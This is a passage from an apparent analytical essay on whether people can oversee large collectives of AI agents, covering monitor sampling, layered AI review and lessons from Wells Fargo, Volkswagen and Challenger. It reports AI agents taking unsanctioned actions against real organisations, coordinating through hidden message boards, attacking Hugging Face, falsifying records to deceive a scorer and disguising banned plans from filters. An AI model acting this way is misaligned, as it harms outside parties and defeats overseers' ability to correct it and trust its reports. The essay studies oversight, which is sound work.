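Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took such action in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI recorded 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no harm.

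Single instances took most of these actions, but Anderson reports that some Mythos 5 instances coordinated with instances in other runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created. A company other than OpenAI trained Mythos 5, so seeking out and working with other agents is not unique to OpenAI's training. Nothing like the organisation on OpenAI's message board developed in the AISI runs, and with so few incidents it is hard to say how often agents would try to coordinate.

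### What these incidents cannot show

Both tests took place under conditions that made trouble more likely. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that block dangerous requests. Anderson notes that the company had also disabled monitoring and that the models had been made less likely to refuse such requests. AISI had disabled some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

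The incidents therefore can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. OpenAI has an interest in this result and describes some of the experiments as preliminary, but clear instructions plausibly help a great deal.

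The agents were also not human-level instances. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls highly capable, and they found previously unknown security flaws. A human-level cap that covered hacking would have excluded them, and a group of average engineers might never have got out of the test environment. The attack is therefore limited evidence about the proposal. However, the agents didn't need unusual skill to leave messages, divide up work, defer to an organiser or join in because others had. Human-level instances could do all of that, and inside a company where they already had the necessary access, they might not need to break in anywhere.

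The group's behaviour may not have been entirely new either. OpenAI's review of its training records showed that agents had sometimes learned to leave messages for one another in places not meant for messages, and that training had rewarded this. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training its models to work with other agents through an official tool. If so, testers could have found part of the problem by testing single instances, for example by leaving a message from another agent where an instance would come across it. This would have shown that the instance was inclined to reply, but not what 1,200 such instances would do together.

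### Whether reading the records would have been enough

A defender of component-wise review can reply that the whole attack was visible in the agents' records. The agents wrote down their reasoning, often bluntly. They said they had found other agents, were looking for ways to cheat, and that the attack was outside their task. The individual actions were also plainly wrong, since an agent that uses somebody else's login details to enter another company's systems has broken the rules, whatever the other agents are doing. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on a sample of the records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

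People had also noticed some of this beforehand. An OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were passing messages and reaching off-limits parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On this view, the incident was a failure to respond to evidence, and we can learn little from it about whether the evidence was there.

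The opposing view is that the evidence was available but its meaning was unclear. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the messages between agents, even after an investigation of damage that agents had done. A single agent leaving a note is a quirk, and staff who saw it might reasonably treat it as one. The behavior becomes alarming only when hundreds of agents read the notes and act on them.

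The investigators had similar trouble when they knew what they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues struggled to interpret the messages and fragments of reasoning without a lot of surrounding context. They mistook the name of the group's main organiser for a stage in one of its projects, and noticed only on their third visit. Some actions would also look innocent in a single agent's record. If an agent breaks its own test environment and fails its task, this looks like an ordinary failure unless the reader knows that the agent did it to collect information for the others.

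The agents had also begun to tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues found a false command or result in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. All the examples they saw came from small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive a scorer that they thought would not read their reasoning. Still, a review that relies on each agent's record can't be more reliable than that record.

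Both sides are partly right, because they answer different questions. Reading individual records closely would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because each step of an attack is itself forbidden. It would have been much less likely to reveal that the agents had an organisation, what its goals were or what it might try next. Staff who blocked the worst agents without understanding this would have left the board in place. That is roughly what happened in early July, when OpenAI shut down the compromised system, erased the messages and resumed testing. The agents had a new board within two days.

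The argument from the records is weakest where every step is allowed. Anderson describes a hacking group that deliberately exploited this weakness in 2025 by splitting a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude instances. Monitoring the tasks separately failed to catch the campaign. Nobody had to plan the price matching in Anthropic's game, where each agent did something a reviewer would normally approve. Only a comparison between agents would reveal what customers were losing.

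## More output than people can review

Premise 5 is that people can review enough of the work. A large collective may produce too much for people to read even once, and comparing every agent with every other takes far longer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand. If so, a human-level cap addresses difficulty, which is the less urgent problem.

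### How many readers it would take

Suppose each of the laboratory's 30,000 instances, a number based on Anthropic's own figures, produces work each day that takes a person half an hour to read. Reading it all would take 15,000 hours a day, or 1,875 people reading for eight hours each. Because the instances also work at weekends, the laboratory would need 2,625 readers if each worked five days a week. If people can read carefully for only four hours a day, it would need 5,250.

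Half an hour is a guess, but peer review offers a comparison. Reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes roughly 1.2 per cent of the effort of writing it. At that rate, an instance working around the clock at human speed needs about 17 minutes of review a day. If instances work ten times as fast, each needs nearly three hours, and the laboratory needs 10,800 readers.

To meet Genewein and colleagues' standard of superintelligence, a collective might have to do in one year what 30,000 experts would do in ten. Reviewing those 300,000 years of work at the NeurIPS rate would take 3,600 people one year. Big companies employ many more people than that, but the reviewers would all have to be experts in the right fields, and reviews of that depth are not very consistent, as the two NeurIPS committees showed.

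Operators could also slow the collective down to match its reviewers. If the laboratory had 500 reviewers, they could read the work of 8,000 instances at half an hour per instance. The laboratory would then have to leave the other 22,000 idle or run them without review.

### What a sample can find

Reviewers who cannot read everything can estimate how common a fault is by reading a random sample, though this is a poor way to find a particular instance.

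Suppose ten of the day's items belong to one harmful scheme, and that any of the ten would give it away. If reviewers read 1 per cent of the items at random, the chance that they read at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

or about 10 per cent. If the agents produce ten such items every day, the reviewers have an even chance of catching the scheme within a week and a 95 per cent chance within a month. They would probably catch a persistent fault, but would probably miss a scheme that needs only one day.

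Larger schemes are easier to find by random sampling. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a random 1 per cent of the agents would have included about seven of them. Somebody would still have had to read those agents' records within hours and understand what they meant.

Sampling works much worse when the harm shows only in a combination of changes. Suppose one instance makes the bank's payment gateway resend unconfirmed requests, and another removes a slow check for repeated requests from the ledger. Each change has a sensible reason, but together they make customers pay twice. If reviewers read each item with an independent chance of 1 per cent, they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading both changes. For an even chance, they would need to read 71 per cent of all items.

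Reading both items is also not the same as comparing them. A thousand items contain

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs. At one minute per pair, comparing them all would take a person about four years. Engineers avoid this by comparing only the parts that affect one another. If each item affects ten others, only 5,000 pairs remain, which would take 83 hours. But the reviewers would need a reliable map of which items affect which, and an instance that changes the system may also change the map.

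### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a software company coped when AI made its developers faster. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI, and the average active developer produced 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

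The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer, and the typical request was longer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Given the growth in the total, the number that nobody reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold. AI review expanded to compensate, from about 19 to 84 per cent of requests.

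The share of requests on which a person wrote a comment also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of these silent approvals may follow careful reading, but the pattern suggests that people have a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and approve the rest with less scrutiny.

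The company's software did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat and even fell slightly, which He and colleagues reasonably regard as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers only reverse a change after somebody notices that it caused a problem, so an undiscovered security hole doesn't affect the revert rate. Developers may also patch a problem instead of reversing the change. Reverts come later than the changes they undo, so their share looks smaller when the total number of pull requests is growing fast. He and colleagues add that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

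The study covers one company, which adopted AI tools enthusiastically and did not limit their use. It shows that the share of changes receiving a written human comment can fall by nearly half at a company without an obvious disaster over the following months. It provides little evidence about rare or deliberately hidden faults, which matter most for judging a superintelligence.

### Code that no person wrote

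When an AI writes a code change instead of a person, the reviewer may be the first human to think about it. Estimates of Claude's share of Anthropic's code range from 80 per cent, in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, to more than 90 per cent, in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*. The Decoder article also reports that human code review has become the company's new bottleneck.

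Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects was rising while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer still on code from accounts that run fleets of agents.

The translation of Bun into Rust shows how much work one person can now be responsible for. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He did much of the translation with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

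According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner set up four copies of the project and had 16 Claude instances work on each. In about two days they translated 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust, and each change went through two adversarial reviews meant to find reasons to reject it. At first none of the new code compiled into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The whole project took 11 days.

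The work added more than a million lines of code. An engineer reading 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to read them once. Sumner relied on the adversarial reviews and on a test suite whose million checks worked whatever language Bun was written in. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he spent most of the 11 days reading the instances' output for signs of trouble. When he found some, he had Claude change the process that produced the code.

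Anthropic has used the Rust version in its Claude Code product since 17 June 2026, and Sumner said that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

This is good evidence for Premise 5 in one kind of work. One engineer took responsibility for a million lines that he could not have read, and the program worked. But the old program and its tests already defined what the new one should do, which is rarely true of new software. Sumner was also describing his employer's model. And users notice crashes much sooner than they notice security holes.

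### Hundreds of proofs at once

The same problem has arisen more publicly in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, that claim results on 372 groups of problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two depended on its construction. A reviewer who received only one of the dependent papers and trusted the earlier one might have found nothing wrong. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why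 are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

Most of the rest still need checking. In late October, Bañuelos's *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (2026) counted 719 remaining manuscripts and noted that nobody yet knew which were right. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, which leaves about 420 without one. If a specialist needs 100 hours to check each of these, checking them all would take 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work. This work is hard to share because only a handful of mathematicians may know a given problem well enough.

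Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. The writing makes these errors harder to find. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", though another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than that label suggests.

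The model was clearly not limited to human level in mathematics, so this case doesn't test the proposal. But much of the trouble came from volume and poor explanation, which a human-level cap would not prevent. OpenAI estimated that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. A collective of AIs that were only competent mathematicians could also write papers faster than specialists could read them.

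### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Reviewers can save the most time by having a machine check the work. With a Lean proof, a mathematician can skip hundreds of pages and read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which might take one hour instead of a hundred.

She also has to know exactly what the machine checked. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company published a written proof that they do not, along with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that the Lean version was not a translation of the written one. In one step, the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean result needs five and is therefore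 weaker. In another, the two versions give different bounds and argue for them differently.

Their simplest example involves the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors p(x) into (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same proof in Lean. The factoring is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the correct value is 1. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who treated this as approval of the original proof would have accepted a false step.

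Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean version establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper, because nobody has certified that step. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation in every case, so people have to compare the two proofs. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that makes this easier by matching the named steps of a formal proof with those of a detailed written one.

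Software tests have the same limit. Bun's tests existed before the translation began, but the bank's new payment service has no earlier version to copy. If the instances write both the service and its tests, they may build the same misunderstanding of what the bank wants into both, and the service will pass anyway. People would at least have to read the tests and decide whether they cover everything important.

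### Reading the riskiest work

Where machines can't check the work, reviewers can concentrate on the items that could do the most harm. Suppose 300 of the day's 30,000 items are dangerous, and a filter flags 90 per cent of them along with 4 per cent of the harmless ones. Reading the 1,458 flagged items takes 91 full-time readers. They will see 270 of the dangerous items, compared with about 15 if they read the same number chosen at random.

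The other 30 dangerous items go through unread every day, and the operators will struggle to learn how many they are missing. Only about one in 950 of the items the filter passed is dangerous, so finding one by reading them at random would take 475 hours on average, or a day's work for 59 readers.

The filter also has to identify which work is risky. Code that handles passwords is an obvious candidate, but risk is harder to spot in code that meets its specification, as the software that shut down the Mars Polar Lander's engines did. The two payment changes that together charge customers twice might each look like routine maintenance. An instance trying to avoid review could also learn what the filter flags, as some of the automated researchers did when they disguised a banned plan.

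Bodkin and colleagues propose a kind of risk-based review that looks at larger units. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research, which might consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. They would question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. If nobody on the team could explain how it works, development of that piece would stop until somebody could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

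Such an audit could catch cases where every change passes review but nobody understands the result. It would take only a few hours of each team's time, and people who expect questions tend to check their work more carefully. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading laboratory that has published such a requirement, so its effects are untested. Auditors could still choose the wrong projects, and a team that understands a design well may still overlook its flaw. Teams also wouldn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably.

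### AI reviewers in layers

A collective can always use more of its own instances as reviewers. Suppose one AI reviewer reads the work of ten instances and writes a report, another reads ten of those reports and summarizes them, and a third reads ten of the summaries. The laboratory would need 3,000 reviewers in the lowest layer, 300 in the middle and 30 at the top, or about one reviewer for every nine workers. Two people could read the 30 reports that the top layer produced each day.

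Layers of review lose information before it reaches people. If each of three layers passes on a serious problem 90 per cent of the time, people will hear about it only 73 per cent of the time. The layers also do little to catch harm that comes from a combination of items. If the operators assign work to reviewers at random, two linked items go to the same reviewer about three times in 10,000, which is hardly better than reading 1 per cent of everything. Higher layers see both items only as summaries, which may leave out the detail that connects them. Grouping items by the part of the system they affect would help a great deal, but it requires the same map of the system that people would need to compare the items themselves.

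AI review does catch problems. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face records it later examined. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise after AI took over much of the reviewing. But researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers, as He and colleagues point out. Bodkin and colleagues quote the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who wrote that his colleagues have no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's output. Copies of a model are likely to miss the same mistakes, so the second copy may approve the first one's errors.

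A reviewer's objections are much easier to check than its approvals. If an AI reviewer reports that a payment fails when the amount is zero, an engineer can try it in a minute. If it reports that it found no faults, she has to repeat the review to know whether to believe it. In difficult fields, even objections can be hard to check. In an essay reprinted as Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, and it called one of the most prominent results a serious hallucination. Deciding whether to believe the AI system that claimed the proof or the one that rejected it required specialists, whose time was already short.

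People can still measure how well AI reviewers catch ordinary faults. They could reread 300 randomly chosen approved items at half an hour each, which takes 150 hours, little enough time to repeat every week. Finding no faults would suggest that at most about 1 per cent of approved items contain one that a person would notice. Rereading would not help with faults that people also miss, or with a reviewer that approves one particular item because it shares a goal with the instance that wrote it.

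## What companies and bureaucracies show

Companies and government departments are groups of human-level agents, and people have tried to oversee them for centuries. Any large company produces more work than outsiders can read. This history of oversight is the closest thing we have to a long test of whether a collective of human-level AI instances can be evaluated.

### The hopeful reading

No single person could design an airliner or do every job in a hospital, but organisations do both. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) treats such groups as historical examples of people creating and trying to control something that outperforms any individual.

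Outsiders oversee these groups without understanding everything inside them. An aviation regulator approves designs, inspects factories and studies accidents, and airliners rarely crash. Most companies publish accounts, pay their taxes and obey the courts when they lose a case. Even fraud investigators, who see organisations at their worst, estimate that a typical organisation loses about 5 per cent of its revenue to fraud each year, according to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). That figure is a professional guess, but it implies that most of the money goes where it should.

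A defender of the proposal can add that companies work without anyone having first solved the problem of composition. They rely on separate departments, internal auditors, limits on who may sign for what, and criminal liability for managers. If these controls are enough for 300,000 employees, they might be enough for 300,000 instances of similar ability.

But companies may be too limited to tell us much about superintelligence. Miles argued that they are broad but no cleverer on a single question than their best specialist. A commenter on the AI Impacts article argued that they also make mistakes outsiders can see. Someone who thinks a modern chess program has blundered should assume she has missed something. By contrast, a company's share price often rises when it sacks its chief executive, because investors had recognised the mistake years earlier. The reply accepted that companies fall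 well short of superintelligence, but said they still provide examples of people trying to constrain a powerful agent in advance.

Companies and bureaucracies are also overseen by organisations much like them. A regulator is made up of trained people who work at the same speed as the people they inspect.

### Paying for work that nobody can see

A principal-agent problem, in economics, arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and whose work she cannot fully observe. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) describes the classic model, which Bengt Holmström published in 1979. In this model, the agent does work whose quality no contract can specify, and the principal sees only an outcome. A product's revenue, for example, depends partly on the quality of the work and partly on luck, such as whether a rival releases something better that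 month.

A fixed salary gives the agent little reason to work hard. If he is paid by results, he can lose money through bad luck, so he will want higher pay to accept the risk. Hiring a supervisor also costs money, and the supervisor is another agent who may shirk. The principal therefore usually accepts some shirking, because removing all of it would cost more than it saved.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) extended the analysis to groups whose members can free-ride on one another's work. Its central theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) states it, is that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can lead them to choose the efficient level of effort.

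The proof is short. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets up the problem with a rule that pays member i an amount sᵢ(x). Because only the team's total output x is observable, the payment can depend only on that total, and the payments must add up to x. A member who decides whether to work another hour compares the cost to him with the rise in his own pay. He will make the best choice for the team only if he receives the full value of what he adds, so his pay must rise by a dollar for each extra dollar of output. This has to be true of everyone. But since the payments add up to the output, the increases must satisfy

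s₁′(x) + s₂′(x) + … + sₙ′(x) = 1

and two or more members cannot each have an increase of 1.

Suppose ten programmers share their earnings equally. A programmer who puts in effort *a* adds *a* to the team's output, at a personal cost of *a*²/2. The team does best when each programmer's effort is 1, which produces 10 at a total cost of 5. But each programmer keeps only a tenth of what he adds, so he chooses an effort of only 0.1. The team then produces 1 at a total cost of 0.05, and its net gain falls from 5 to 0.95.

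Holmstrom's remedy is to add a principal who does none of the work and can keep the money if the team falls short. She might pay each programmer 1 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. Anyone who slacks then loses his payment, so working fully is his best choice as long as he expects the others to do so. Holmstrom thought this gave firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. The scheme is harsh when output also depends on luck, because a team can work fully and still go unpaid.

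AI instances don't need wages, and nobody knows whether they mind effort. The closest equivalent to pay is the reward they receive in training, and Ngo described how it is also hard there to work out which members of a group deserve the credit. Unlike employers, developers can run the same job again without one member and see what changes. Doing this for each of 30,000 instances would take 30,000 more runs, so in practice they would test a sample.

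### Many hands

Even a principal who knows exactly what everyone did may be unable to tell who was to blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome if her actions or omissions helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Members of large organisations often protest that someone else would have done the same. Thompson rejects this excuse because, if it worked for one of them, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible. He also thinks an executive cannot plead ignorance of a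 mistake if she should have known that such mistakes were likely. However, even after investigators have identified every individual's faults, those faults may add up to much less than the harm.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, compares two official inquiries. A national commission traced the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes. The commission on the September 11 attacks deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It wrote that agencies had not shared information, but often did not name the people who should have shared it. Thompson thinks this weakened its recommendations, since nobody can redesign a job without knowing what its holder did or failed to do.

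His own remedy is to make named people responsible for an organisation's structure. They would watch for arrangements likely to cause harm and be held accountable if they failed to act. They need to be independent but also to know the organisation well, which usually comes from years inside it and friendships with its staff. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were independent but lacked this knowledge, and they were slow to recognise the agents' main organiser.

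### Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts

In September 2016 American authorities announced $185 million in penalties against Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's own analysis found about two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised, a figure it later raised to as many as 3.5 million.

Wells Fargo had been checking individual employees all along, and dismissed about 5,300 of them for sales misconduct over roughly five years. In a 2017 report, the bank's independent directors blamed its sales targets and the pressure managers put on staff to meet them. They also criticised the departments responsible for controlling misconduct for handling each complaint or lawsuit separately and missing chances to connect them. The chief executive had found it reassuring that the bank dismissed only about 1 per cent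 of its branch staff for such misconduct each year.

Each dismissal may have been fair, but the next employee inherited the same target. A reviewer would have needed thousands of files, or a comparison of branches with different targets, to see that the bank was producing dishonest bankers, because a single file would have shown only one dishonest banker. The bank's staff didn't need a common plan, since each of them was responding to the same pressure.

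An operator who replaces a misbehaving instance with a new one could make the same mistake. If the cause lies in the task or the training, the new instance will probably behave the same way.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. It turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

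Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed regulators' emissions tests, and repeating the same test a thousand times would have given the same result. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They published their measurements in 2014, and regulators then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation.

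Many people inside Volkswagen could have explained the software it used to cheat US emissions tests. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its engineers began designing the software around 2006. Some objected, but a manager told them to continue and not to get caught. An employee finally explained the software to Californian regulators in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions.

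This case supports the worry about sandbagging, because the cars behaved well only when somebody was checking. It also shows that a large group of ordinary people can keep a secret for about nine years, even when some of them think it is wrong.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. Cold had made the rubber less able to close the gap.

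The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The senior officials who gave final approval never heard of the engineers' advice.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that, for the most part, nobody had broken the rules. Engineers first found unexpected damage to an O-ring in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. After several years, a flaw that the original design did not allow had become normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation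 of deviance.

A reviewer who checked whether each engineer had followed the procedure would therefore have approved nearly every step. The evidence of a problem was in the pattern across flights. The commission found signs of heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights launched at lower temperatures. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been less than half a per cent. On the evening before the launch, the engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damage, which hid the connection between temperature and damage.

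This case is the closest of the three to an AI collective doing research. Capable people did careful work under formal review, and the organisation still reached the wrong conclusion.

### How organisational fraud comes to light

Famous failures are a biased sample, since a fraud that an auditor stops in its first week rarely becomes famous. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has a broader sample of 2,402 cases in which people misused their jobs to enrich themselves. Its members investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025.

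Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds. Internal audit found 15 per cent and external audit about 2 per cent, although 83 per cent of the victims had their financial statements externally audited. More than half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds, more than internal and external audit combined.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median time to detection |
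|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43 per cent | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15 per cent | 12 months |
| External audit | 2 per cent | 18 months |
| All cases | 100 per cent | 12 months |

Audits may still be useful despite these figures. Auditors of financial statements mainly look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and some employees may stay honest because they expect an audit. The study includes only frauds that somebody found, so it doesn't measure what share of all frauds each method catches.

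Some kinds of checking find fraud sooner. Frauds exposed by automated transaction monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months, and those exposed by surveillance 6 months. Organisations that used surprise audits had median losses 50 per cent lower than those that didn't, and found frauds in half the time. Better-run organisations may be more likely to use surprise audits, which could explain part of the difference. But the result fits the Volkswagen case, because it is harder to prepare for a test that comes without warning.

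Fraud tends to cause larger losses when people collude. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together. Many controls rely on one employee checking another, and these controls fail when the two collude.

### Where a collective of AI instances differs

Operators can see far more of what AI instances do than employers can see of their staff, because instances usually communicate through systems that can store every message, while a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. Investigators of Wells Fargo could not search every exchange between managers and staff about sales targets. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the instances' records in a ledger that only allows additions. Each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint that depends on the entries before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. This guards against later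 tampering, but it doesn't stop an instance from writing something false or give reviewers more time to read. On balance, the fuller record makes an AI collective much easier to evaluate than a company, as long as the instances write in a language people understand.

Operators can also repeat an experiment with exact copies. No company can hire the same person a thousand times, but a laboratory could give a thousand copies a demanding sales target and another thousand an easy one. If 30 copies with the demanding target invented customers and only 10 with the easy one did, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. A test like this might have shown that Wells Fargo's sales targets encouraged fraud before any customer lost money. It works only if the copies can't tell that they are being tested, whereas Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

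Copies share dispositions as well as skills, which has both good and bad effects. Human organisations lose a great deal to rivalry between departments, and Tomašev and colleagues expect less conflict among copies of one model. But quarrels and divided loyalties are also what lead people to report one another. Suppose fifty employees know about a fraud, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

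1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or about 92 per cent. Now suppose the fifty are copies that would all make the same choice. The chance is then only 5 per cent. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they see different information and their answers vary a little at random. At Volkswagen the silence lasted about nine years even though people there had different consciences and careers.

Disagreement also helps groups catch honest mistakes. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved puzzles. On the hardest problems, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. A copy of the proposer may be less likely to notice the error.

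However, developers can choose which dispositions the copies share. If they trained a model to report wrongdoing reliably, all 30,000 instances would be potential whistleblowers, which no company can expect of its staff. The instances would need somewhere to send their reports. In the case study of agents trying to prove conjectures, some agents objected to the cheating but had no way to stop it. Reporting channels seem to matter for people too. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one.

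A collective can act faster than its overseers can respond. The typical fraud took about 12 months to find, and an instance that works at ten times human speed could do ten years' work in that time. The authorities punished Wells Fargo years after the first dismissals. The agents in OpenAI's test attacked Hugging Face about three days after they began exchanging messages, too soon for any court or regulator to have intervened.

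Finally, an instance has no career, savings or freedom to lose. Employees may stay honest partly because they fear dismissal or prison, and Holmstrom's penalty works because the programmers want the money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could deposit a bond before taking on risky work and lose the bond if they behave maliciously or negligently. The proposal would also link every agent to a legally identifiable owner. The bond would give the owner a reason to choose agents carefully, but it would deter the agent only if training had made the agent care about money.

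Responsibility then falls on people, and the problem of many hands returns. The record may show which instance did what, but the instance can't answer for it, and each staff member can say they didn't know. Thompson's remedy seems more useful here than in a human company. A laboratory could name one person responsible for how the instances divide their work and another responsible for what they may access. Either could be held responsible for harm without having approved the action that caused it.

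### Supervising machines like junior officials

Danzig (2022), a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that bureaucracies and markets are artificial intelligences, not just analogous to them. People invented both to handle more information than one mind can. They reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or the entries on a form, and find patterns in those inputs. This makes them powerful, but they miss whatever the inputs leave out. Like machines, they can also produce results that nobody can fully trace.

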